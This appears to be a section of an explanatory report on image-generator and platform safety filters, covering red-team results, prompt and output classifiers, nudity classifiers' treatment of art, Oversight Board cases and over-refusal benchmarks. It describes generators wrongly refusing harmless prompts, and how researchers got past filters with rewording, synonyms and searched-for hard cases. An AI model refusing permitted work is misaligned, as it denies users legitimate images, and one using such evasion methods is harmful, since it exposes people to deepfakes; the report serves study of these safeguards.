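OpenAI's own test does not show the same decline. Across all subjects, 1.41% of its adversarial prompts got a violating picture through with Flare, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. For sexual content the rates were 1.04% and 2.07%, apparently two and four pictures out of 193, which is too few to show a change. Both companies' results could be right, because OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts while White Circle searched for strategies that worked, and a new model can do as well as its predecessor on known prompts but be easier to defeat with new ones.

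White Circle has a commercial interest in the subject. Infobae reports that its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent safety tests. Such a rule could bring business to a company like his. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions about the findings from the technology site Ars Technica. White Circle suggested that newer models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put capability ahead of safeguards, but has not shown that either is the cause. The OpenAI figures describe an older product. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* reports that Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026.

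Blocking one known attack may not stop similar ones. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness that allowed nude deepfakes of real people, but that Mindgard's researchers showed the BBC that another approach still worked.

### Checking meaning and training on hard cases

Latent Guard, Liu and colleagues' prompt filter, still has a list of blocked concepts but compares meanings instead of spellings. The generator's text encoder produces an embedding for each part of the prompt. For each blocked concept, a small added network combines these embeddings into one, giving more weight to the parts related to that concept. The filter blocks the prompt if the combined embedding is close enough to the concept's own. An operator can add or remove concepts without retraining the network.

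To train the filter, the researchers had a language model write unsafe prompts and then a harmless near-copy of each. For example, "a man gets murdered" was paired with "a man gets kissed". Comparing the two teaches the network which part of the sentence makes it unsafe. When the researchers left out the safe prompts, the filter's AUC-ROC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

The table shows accuracy on the original prompts, on the versions with synonyms, and on versions altered by an existing automated attack.

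| Prompt filter | Original | Synonyms | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The language model did best against the automated attack but took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about 0.001 seconds. The language model was small by current standards, so a newer one might be more accurate.

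Latent Guard still makes too many errors to work alone. Half the test prompts were safe, so an accuracy of 86.8% means its false positive rate and miss rate add up to about 26%. It also depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues removed half of them, its accuracy on a separate collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

Output filters can benefit from hard training examples too, as OpenAI found when it retrained DALL·E 3's filter to catch small sexual details. Developers could also train on edited pictures to address the weakness found in the July 2026 audit, though this may not help with edits they did not think of. Checking a picture in sections also helps catch small details, but it takes more computing and can produce more false positives.

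Alecci and colleagues point out that simple edits take little effort and are easy to automate, while a service may need repeated checks, additional classifiers or human reviewers to counter them. At OpenAI's scale, any extra check would have to run on billions of pictures a week.

### Limiting attempts

A service can also limit how many times a user can try. Suppose it suspends an account after five refusals, and each adversarial prompt has a 2% chance of success. The user's chance of getting a prohibited picture before the suspension is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, compared with 64% for 50 attempts. A user who opens ten accounts can still make 50 attempts, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

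The same rule would also suspend some innocent users. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests, someone who makes 200 of them has about a 5% chance of reaching five refusals. The risk is much greater for people whose ordinary work resembles prohibited material. If the filter wrongly blocks 10% of their acceptable requests, they would reach five refusals after about 50 such requests on average.

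Reviewing an account's behaviour can reduce this problem, because a reviewer can tell an illustrator whose drawings are sometimes blocked from someone who keeps rewording the same prohibited request. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse of its image tools, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. This takes staff time, and employees may read users' prompts. It isn't possible when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

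### Several layers

Services often combine filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three filters each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of violations. But filters tend to miss the same violations, which makes the combined miss rate higher than this calculation suggests.

Suppose one violation in ten is hard to detect, and each filter misses 55% of the hard violations and 5% of the easy ones. Each filter still misses 10% overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05). If the filters' errors are independent within each group, the share of violations that every filter misses is much higher than the product of their overall miss rates.

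| Number of filters | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

With three filters, the true miss rate is about 17 times the predicted rate, and nearly all the misses are hard cases, which a determined user will look for. About 17% of hard violations get past all three filters, so ten independent attempts with hard cases would have about an 84% chance of at least one success.

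OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often two safety layers, a prompt check and an image check, would have missed the same violating pictures. Of 685 such pictures, the image check missed 87, the prompt check missed 156, and both missed 27. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 20 (87 × 156/685). A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so the errors were probably somewhat correlated. In the product's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, both checks missed 58 of 464 violating pictures, close to the 56 expected from independent errors.

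This is fairly good evidence that a prompt check and an image check complement each other on OpenAI's test prompts. They may not do so against someone who searches for prompts that get past both.

The same test shows that an earlier safeguard can make later ones look worse. The two checks together missed 12.5% of violating pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode. But the thinking model had already turned many prohibited requests into harmless pictures, and the remaining violations were probably harder to detect. The share of all test images that were either harmless or blocked was almost the same in the two modes, at 99.2% and 99.1%.

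Layers of filtering add the most protection when they use different information. Two classifiers built on CLIP are likely to miss the same content, while an account's history may reveal a pattern that no single image shows. If every layer applies the same policy, adding more layers will not catch a harm that the policy leaves out.

An extra layer can also block many more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a test based on conversations in which outside testers tried to get around the safeguards. With only the prompt and output filters, the system produced violating material in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

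## How do filters treat nudity in art?

Nude figures in art show what nudity filters look for, so artists are among those most exposed to false positives. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested how often filters block such work, using three publicly downloadable classifiers: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (the model Yahoo uses) and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

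The researchers ran each classifier on three sets of images. The first contained 143 contemporary artworks showing nudity that social media platforms and other online services had censored, mostly between 2016 and 2023. Nearly 80 artists had given these works to the campaign group Don't Delete Art, and about two thirds of the works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The second set contained 3,173 works tagged as male or female nudes on WikiArt, an online art collection. The third contained 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, all recent, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on them.

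| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also let through more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that Private Detector is more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at telling art from pornography. The WikiArt results support this, since NudeNet flagged nearly the same share of those works as Private Detector (8.0% against 7.4%) but missed only 4.2% of the pornography. OpenNSFW2 did worse than NudeNet on all three collections.

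The figures for the censored art are less precise than the others because the collection is small. For NudeNet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 43%.

### How much of the blocked material is art?

The share of flagged images that are art depends on how much art a service receives. Suppose a website for artists gets 1,000 nude images, of which 900 are art and 100 are pornography. At the rates in the table, NudeNet would flag about 312 of the artworks (34.7% of 900) and 96 of the pornographic images (95.8% of 100). About three quarters of the 408 flagged images would be art.

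The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures, and for art that NudeNet flags as rarely as it flags the WikiArt nudes.

| Art as a share of all nude images | Art as a share of blocked images, at 34.7% | Art as a share of blocked images, at 8.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 43% |
| 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% |

The same nudity classifier could be useful on a site that attracts a lot of pornography but a nuisance on a gallery's site.

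*DiffusionDB* (2022) is a collection of images that people made with Stable Diffusion, taken from a chat server that prohibited NSFW content, so violations should have been uncommon. The researchers labelled 5,000 images by hand and compared their labels with an NSFW detector's scores. They found that the detector caught 97% of the NSFW images, but only 31.5% of the images it flagged were NSFW. The sample included all kinds of pictures, so these figures aren't specific to art.

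### Differences by sex, period and style

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes on WikiArt significantly more often than male ones. OpenNSFW2 showed no clear difference overall. Each cell below gives the share of works flagged, first for those showing women, then for those showing men.

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
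| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |
| All periods | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |

NudeNet flagged women more often in every period, so changes in how common female nudes were can't fully explain the overall gap. The gap could still come from the works themselves, if painters gave women sexual poses more often.

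Older works generally had higher rates, especially with OpenNSFW2. This may be because painters before 1900 more often depicted skin realistically. The study did not test this explanation, but it would also fit the high rates for the censored art, much of which is photographic.

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion filter, for the same bias in ordinary photographs. The study used two collections of captioned or labelled photographs, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO, and treated them all as safe. The table gives the share each classifier flagged.

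| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, a conventional neural network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's CLIP-based classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier has by far the largest gap. Some of the flags behind its 18.5% may be correct, because GCC's loose collection method let in more suggestive pictures. But it also flagged women about six times as often as men in MSCOCO. Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged women were doing everyday things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity.

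Earlier studies of Stable Diffusion left open whether its filter is stricter with pictures of women or its generator makes more sexual pictures of them. These results come from real photographs, so the generator played no part, and the filter's bias was small in one collection and absent in the other. The generator may therefore account for much of the difference between women and men in the earlier studies.

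To see what triggered the errors, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed. LAION's classifier responded mainly to faces, particularly women's. In one picture it responded mainly to a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. Such a classifier could flag a clothed portrait of a woman as well as a nude. The Stable Diffusion filter reacted less to faces and more to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, probably because some of its 17 concepts are anatomical terms.

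All three classifiers flagged photographs of people with lighter skin more often than those of people with darker skin. In GCC, the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 5.2% of the lighter-skinned group and 1.6% of the darker-skinned group. The collection had about eight times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people, so Leu and colleagues advise caution. They measured only false positives, so their audit can't show whether the classifiers miss more violations in pictures of one group than of another.

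Riccio and colleagues' three classifiers often disagreed about which artworks were unsafe. Of the 143 censored works, all three agreed on passing 55 and on flagging only 5, about as many as they would have flagged in common if each had flagged works at random at its own rate. On WikiArt they flagged 81 works in common, compared with about 7 expected by chance, but they still disagreed on more than a third of the collection. One service may therefore block an artist's work that another allows.

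Zinaida Serebriakova painted 11 of the 81 works that all three classifiers flagged. Those 11 make up 21% of her 53 paintings among WikiArt's nudes, while all three flagged 2.6% of the whole collection. They all flagged only 3 of Amedeo Modigliani's 54 paintings. Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that some artistic styles are more likely to be censored. Composition may matter too, since they noticed that the works flagged by all three tended to place the body near the centre, with fewer objects around it.

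### Training on art and adding words

Riccio and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on WikiArt nudes labelled safe and Reddit pornography labelled unsafe. All three became more than 95% accurate on new images from the same two sources. But the share of the censored art they correctly classified as safe changed little for NudeNet (65.3% to 64.3%), rose for OpenNSFW2 (52.1% to 57.9%) and fell sharply for Private Detector (78.5% to 57.9%).

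The researchers suggest that visual information may not be enough to separate the censored art from pornography. A simpler explanation is the training set. WikiArt consists largely of paintings, while most pornography on Reddit is photographic, so the classifier could have scored well just by telling paintings from photographs. It would then have misclassified many of the censored works, since most are photographs or drawings that look like photographs. Fine-tuning on photographic art would test this, but such a collection is hard to obtain.

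Their other method used CLIP without further training. They chose five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and turned them into embeddings. Each phrase adds to its group's total, and adds more the closer its embedding is to the picture's. The method assigns the picture to the group with the greater total. Unlike the Stable Diffusion filter, this method stores acceptable concepts as well as forbidden ones, so a strong resemblance to art can outweigh some resemblance to pornography.

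With all ten phrases, it correctly passed 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 82.8% of the pornography. It beat Private Detector on all three collections. Compared with NudeNet, though, it gave up some pornography to save art. The average of the share of art passed and the share of pornography caught shows how the two compare overall:

| Average of art passed and pornography caught | NudeNet | CLIP with ten phrases |
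|---|---|---|
| Censored art and pornography | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| WikiArt nudes and pornography | 93.9% | 90.4% |

CLIP is slightly better on one comparison and slightly worse on the other. Riccio and colleagues report a 29.7% improvement over NudeNet on the censored art. However, that figure is a relative gain, from 65.3% to 84.7%, and it doesn't account for the extra pornography that got through.

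The method is called multimodal because it compares images with text, but the text is the same ten phrases for every picture. CLIP received no title, artist's name or caption. Its results therefore show that the pixels hold more information about the difference between art and pornography than the fine-tuned classifiers had used. Some of that information may relate to how polished an image looks rather than to its purpose, since most of the pornography CLIP let through showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse.

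### Which of these blocks are mistakes?

The share of artworks a classifier flags is its false positive rate only if it should pass every artwork, as Riccio and colleagues assume. A service may have a different rule. The policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a nudity category that includes "artistic, photographic, or editorial nudity" with no sexual intent. Under that rule, all 143 censored works would be violations, and Private Detector would perform worst of the three classifiers.

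The social network Bluesky also has a nudity label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the label covers fine-art photographs and life drawing along with naturism and casual selfies. Separating non-sexual nudity from pornography lets a service treat them differently, but a classifier still has to tell them apart.

Researchers who try to remove nudity from generators often define it very broadly. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. By that standard, a picture of a clothed saint with bare feet would count as nudity. An automatic judge in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) flagged a picture of a white female statue as a violation because its breasts and buttocks were visible. This is a single example, but the judge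 flagged the picture even though it correctly recognised the statue, so better recognition alone would not have helped.

The labels in the training data matter too. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes adding safe images from WikiArt to an NSFW classifier's "drawing" category, which counted as acceptable. Pornographic drawings had a separate category that counted as NSFW. If the developers left out painted nudes, the classifier learned only that other paintings are safe. While building a moderation system, Bao, Wang and colleagues also found inconsistent or disputed labels in five public test sets (*VMODA*, 2025), and the maintainers of two confirmed corrections.

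Every work in the main collection had already been censored. If platforms use similar classifiers, these are the works most likely to trigger one, so the rate for contemporary nude art in general is probably lower than 34.7%. But platforms had also censored the 55 works that all three classifiers passed, perhaps because they used stricter filters or rules, or older and less accurate ones. Complaints from other users may also have prompted some removals. *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence* (Riccio, 2025) describes interviews in which five artists suspected this.

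Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers in place of the private systems that large platforms use. They think the technology is similar, but the disagreements among the three classifiers show how much similar models can differ. The results also matter beyond social media, because *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, used Bumble's detector as one of three filters on its images. When such a filter removes nude artworks, the generator has fewer examples of artistic nudity to learn from.

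The interviews, first published in *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024), also illustrate how wrongful blocks can harm artists. All 14 artists had experienced online censorship. More than half had given up part of their practice to avoid it, for example by moving from photography to another medium, and one had to stop selling work through Instagram. The sample can't show how common such losses are, because the researchers sought out artists who had been affected.

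### Can a picture be both art and pornography?

A rule that allows art and blocks pornography assumes that no picture is both. The Oxford dictionary definition that Riccio and colleagues quote supports this assumption by describing pornography as "intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". Philosophers disagree about whether a picture can be both art and pornography.

*Erotic art and pornographic pictures* (Levinson, 2005) argued that a picture can't coherently aim to be both art and pornography. Appreciating art involves paying attention to how the picture presents its subject, but the maker of pornography wants viewers to ignore this and respond to the body as if they were seeing it directly. In Levinson's view, these two ways of looking are incompatible.

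Mag Uidhir reached the same conclusion from a different premise in *Why pornography can't be art* (2009). Pornography's purpose is to arouse people, no matter how. If an artwork has a purpose, it must achieve that purpose in a particular way, so pornography can't be art.

One objection to both arguments is that a picture can have more than one purpose. A photographer may want to arouse viewers and also care about how the composition arouses them, and viewers can focus on the body one moment and the lighting the next. Vasilaki argued in 2010 that some pornography may be art. Riccio and colleagues note that some artists use explicit material to make viewers question the boundary between art and pornography.

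For their experiment, Riccio and colleagues needed only the weaker claim that typical examples of art and pornography differ. Typical art is original, complex and invites contemplation, while typical pornography is formulaic and aims at arousal. This difference is a reasonable basis for comparing WikiArt with pornographic Reddit forums, but it helps much less with borderline works, where people are most likely to contest the classifier's decision.

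If Levinson and Mag Uidhir are right, every such work is either art or pornography, depending on its maker's purpose, which a filter can only estimate from the picture. Otherwise, some works are both, and there is no correct way to choose one label. A service can avoid much of this dispute by basing its rule on what the picture shows, such as a sexual act, and deciding separately whether to exempt art.

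### Asking a generator for a nude

A generator's prompt filter can block an artistic nude before any image is made. In their audit of five generators, Riccio and colleagues sent 30 prompts about artistic nudity, covering Western painting, African tribal art, Indian sculpture, Australian rock art and the performing arts. All five generators rejected every prompt containing "nude" or a related word, including requests for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture.

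Stability AI's models and Midjourney sometimes produced nudes based on famous works when the prompt didn't contain the word, and their output filters usually let these images through. One word in the request could therefore determine whether similar pictures were allowed. The filters also didn't match the companies' published rules. Stability AI's guidelines prohibited only explicit nudity, so its prompt filter was stricter than its policy. Midjourney's guidelines prohibited all nudity, so its output filter was more lenient than its policy.

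In results from 2024, DALL·E 3 moderated 25 of the 30 prompts (83%), sometimes only after it had made the pictures. The researchers used Microsoft's service, whose guidelines mentioned only explicit nudity, whereas OpenAI's prohibited non-explicit nudity. They also searched for the same prompts on Google Images and got thousands of results for each. Users can turn off the SafeSearch filter there to see nudes.

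## How do filters treat medical and news images?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans most nudity and gore on its platforms but allows some of it for medical, educational or news purposes. A filter that correctly detects a bare breast or an open wound still makes a mistake if it removes an image that one of these exceptions covers. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, publishes its reasons when it reviews a removal, so outsiders can study some of Meta's mistakes in detail. These cases involve pictures and videos that people uploaded, and only some of their lessons apply to image generators.

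### A breast-cancer campaign

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram as part of a national breast-cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity in photographs removed the post.

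The rule banned uncovered female nipples except in health-related situations, which explicitly included breast cancer awareness. The classifier correctly detected nudity in the picture, but the rule allowed the post. The automated system failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture.

The user appealed. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had said that humans would not review every appeal, and it learned of the error only when the Board took up the case. The company then applied the exception and restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign ended.

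The removal notice cited Instagram's guidelines, which allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The exception for breast cancer awareness was in Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied to Instagram. A user who read only the rules in the notice would have concluded the removal was correct.

Facebook asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had reached it. The Board disagreed, partly because when software enforces a policy without human involvement, the software's decisions are in practice the policy. It also noted that the rule treats male and female nipples differently, so an inaccurate classifier mainly restricts what women can post. The Board accepted that a service may have to remove non-consensual intimate imagery automatically to prevent immediate harm. But it wanted Facebook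 to do this under its rules on sexual exploitation instead of enforcing the general nudity rule too broadly.

Facebook improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that during 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. This suggests that the Brazilian post was not an isolated case. The figure isn't an error rate, though, because the reviewers may have decided that some of the posts did break the rules. The software only had to detect that a post might concern breast cancer, and people made the final judgment.

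### "Terror of War"

In 1972, Nick Ut of the Associated Press photographed children fleeing a napalm attack in South Vietnam. One of them, nine-year-old Kim Phuc, was naked. The photograph, "Terror of War", won a Pulitzer Prize. In 2016 a Norwegian writer included it in a Facebook post about pictures that changed the history of warfare, and Facebook deleted it and suspended his account.

One person flagged the "Napalm Girl" post on Facebook and another deleted it, according to Texas Public Radio's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016), so the removal was not a classifier's mistake. The moderator may have been following instructions. In *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*, Reuters and Toh (2016) reported that, according to two former employees, Facebook had used the photograph in training as an example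 of a post to remove. Trainers told moderators that it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent, and that it violated the policy despite its historical significance. A classifier that applied this policy perfectly would also have removed the photograph.

Facebook reversed its decision to remove the photograph after a Norwegian newspaper editor published an open letter on his front page and Norway's prime minister posted the photograph herself. In a statement quoted in DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016), the company said the value of letting people share an "iconic image of historical importance" outweighed the value of removing it.

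A month later, Facebook turned this decision into a general exception. Under Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the company can leave up material that may break its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm, but only in rare cases and after a thorough review. Fortune (2016) cited a Reuters report that at least five senior executives regularly directed content policy and made editorial decisions, particularly in high-profile controversies. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, Facebook vice presidents Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) acknowledged that whether an image is newsworthy is "highly subjective".

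Such an exception protects famous photographs much better than unknown ones. Executives can review a picture that a prime minister has defended. But Osofsky also said Facebook had to screen millions of posts a week, so an equally important photograph by an unknown witness might never reach an executive.

### Footage of war and repression

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, Meta lowered the threshold of its classifier for graphic violence on content from the region, accepting more false positives to miss fewer violations. In November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed dead and injured people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's automated systems removed the video, as the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) recounts.

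The rule banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether any organs were visible. It added that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the video for adults only, with a warning screen.

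The user had already appealed to Meta, but the system rejected the appeal automatically because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Reusing the same classifiers' results was unlikely to correct their mistake, and this procedure makes a filter's most confident errors the hardest to reverse. The high score also means that the original threshold might have blocked this video too, even if it would have let other wrongly removed posts through.

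The Oversight Board also found that the policy's introduction allowed people to share graphic material to condemn or raise awareness of human rights abuses, but the rule itself contained no such exception for videos of visible organs. Meta told its reviewers to follow the letter of the rule. Its automated systems also did not appear to be set up to add a warning screen when the context called for one.

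Meta stored its new decision along with the video so that its systems would treat identical copies the same way. This applies one human judgment many times with little effort, but it does not help with a different video of the same strike. The Board also objected that Meta does not recommend videos with a warning screen to adults, which reduces their audience. It considered this unjustified for footage of possible human rights abuses.

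The most recent decision, from 1 September 2026, concerns two Instagram videos of people who appeared to have died during a crackdown on protests in Iran. A self-described journalist posted one from a Tehran hospital. Another user posted one from morgues in Mashhad to help people find the bodies of relatives. Meta removed both videos and restored them after the Oversight Board intervened, according to the Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026). The decision doesn't state whether software or a person removed them.

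Four earlier reversals appear in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026). The table gives Meta's reasons for restoring all six posts.

| Post | Why Meta restored it | Warning screen |
|---|---|---|
| People burned in a gas explosion in Mexico City | The burns showed no redness, blistering or similar signs that the rule covers | No |
| Other victims, apparently of the same explosion | The video darkened, so the injuries were not visible | No |
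| Ukrainian news report on a soldier whose throat had been cut | Meta allows still images of such wounds behind a warning | Yes |
| Dermatology teacher's video of skin peeling from a hand | It showed only surface flesh, with no organs, bones or muscle | No |
| Bodies in a Tehran hospital | The caption raised awareness, and the bodies were in bags in a medical setting | Yes |
| Bodies in Mashhad morgues | The same reasons | Yes |

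Only the Iranian reversals depended on the purpose of the post. The dermatology video was educational, but Meta restored it because of what it showed. A filter that recognised injuries more accurately, or distinguished still images from moving ones, might have avoided the first four mistakes without assessing why people posted the material.

Purpose can affect whether Meta allows such videos, but only if the case reaches specialised staff. After a policy review, the company decided to keep removing the videos by default and to allow them with a warning when those staff have additional context. The Oversight Board points out that much of the footage's value comes in the first hours and days, when it can inform the public or help identify victims. Iran's government had also suspended internet access, which left fewer other sources of information.

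### How common are these mistakes?

Few measurements exist of how often filters wrongly flag clinical, anatomical, breastfeeding, war and protest images. The cases above don't show the error rate, because the Board chooses its cases from appeals, and both 2026 decisions are of a type that covers only removals Meta has already admitted were wrong. The same decisions could result whether a filter wrongly removed one war report in ten or one in ten thousand.

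Existing test collections don't fill the gap either. A filter that blocks an ordinary picture of a patient or a protest may be correct under the labels in *UnsafeBench*, though blocking it would be a mistake for a hospital or a newspaper.

In the breast-cancer decision, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook regularly check a representative sample of automated removals. Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 50 mistakes. The estimated share of wrongful removals would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6.5%. This check would measure the filter's precision, but measuring its false positive rate for medical images would require a collection of acceptable medical images.

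### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Researchers have measured wrongful refusals by generators more systematically, though not separately for medicine or news. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as requests for a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth* or a school nurse handing out pamphlets about safe sex.

They built the collection in five steps:

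1. They started with harmless questions that overcautious language models tend to refuse, and used GPT-4o to sort them into nine categories.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, it wrote new prompts instead, because the original questions were too mild or too odd.
3. The same model removed prompts that it judged harmful. The researchers checked 100 prompts per category by hand. In every category, at least 92% of those that Gemini had called harmless really were.
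4. Software removed near-duplicates.
5. Chameleon-7B, another model, responded to each prompt eight times. The researchers kept only prompts that it refused often enough.

For the main test, the researchers drew 200 prompts from each category and had Gemini turn these into 1,785 harmful counterparts, without disguising the harmful content. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each system refused, with the average for harmful prompts in the last row. DALL·E 3 appears twice because the researchers tested it through both OpenAI's developer interface (the API) and the ChatGPT website, where they used only 100 prompts per category.

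| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy, organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
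| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average, harmless prompts | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| Average, harmful prompts | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |

At its strictest setting, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless violent prompts and 97.0% of the harmful ones, which comes close to banning violence as a subject. Stable Diffusion 3.5 used the old CLIP-based safety checker and refused almost nothing. That checker screens only for sexual content, and even there the model refused only 16.5% of the harmful prompts.

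Cheng and colleagues found that safer systems generally refused more harmless requests. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that ranking the systems by safety and by refusals of harmless requests gave the same order. But through the API, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. The researchers attribute this to its use of a language model to check prompts.

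The two versions of DALL·E 3 show how many more harmless prompts a stricter filter can block. The researchers suspect that the website and the API use the same filters, but that the website applies stricter rules. The website refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the API did, but also 33 points more of the harmless ones. If a service received nine harmless prompts of this kind for each harmful one, the stricter version would refuse about 16 additional harmless prompts for every additional harmful one.

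These percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests are refused, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause refusals. Comparisons between categories are also unreliable, because prompts about illegal activities stayed in the collection only if Chameleon-7B refused them all eight times, while prompts about self-harm or sexual content needed only one refusal. This stricter rule may partly explain the high refusal rates for illegal activities.

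How the prompts were selected could also explain why FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3's website showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues see these results as a sign of serious flaws in the filters, but they had kept the harmless prompts because another model refused them, and they did not select the harmful ones this way.

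Some refusals may also have been correct. The test counts every refusal of a harmless prompt as a mistake, even if the generator had produced a picture that broke the rules. Three vision-language models classified an average of 5% to 11% of the pictures produced from harmless prompts as harmful, depending on the system.

The researchers also tried to prevent refusals by having Gemini reword the harmless prompts. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals on DALL·E 3's website fell from 74.0% to 3.0%, but only 44.0% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66.2% for sexual content. A nurse who asked for a diagram of a specific symptom might get a picture after rewording, but it might not show the symptom.

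All these systems date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't describe current products.

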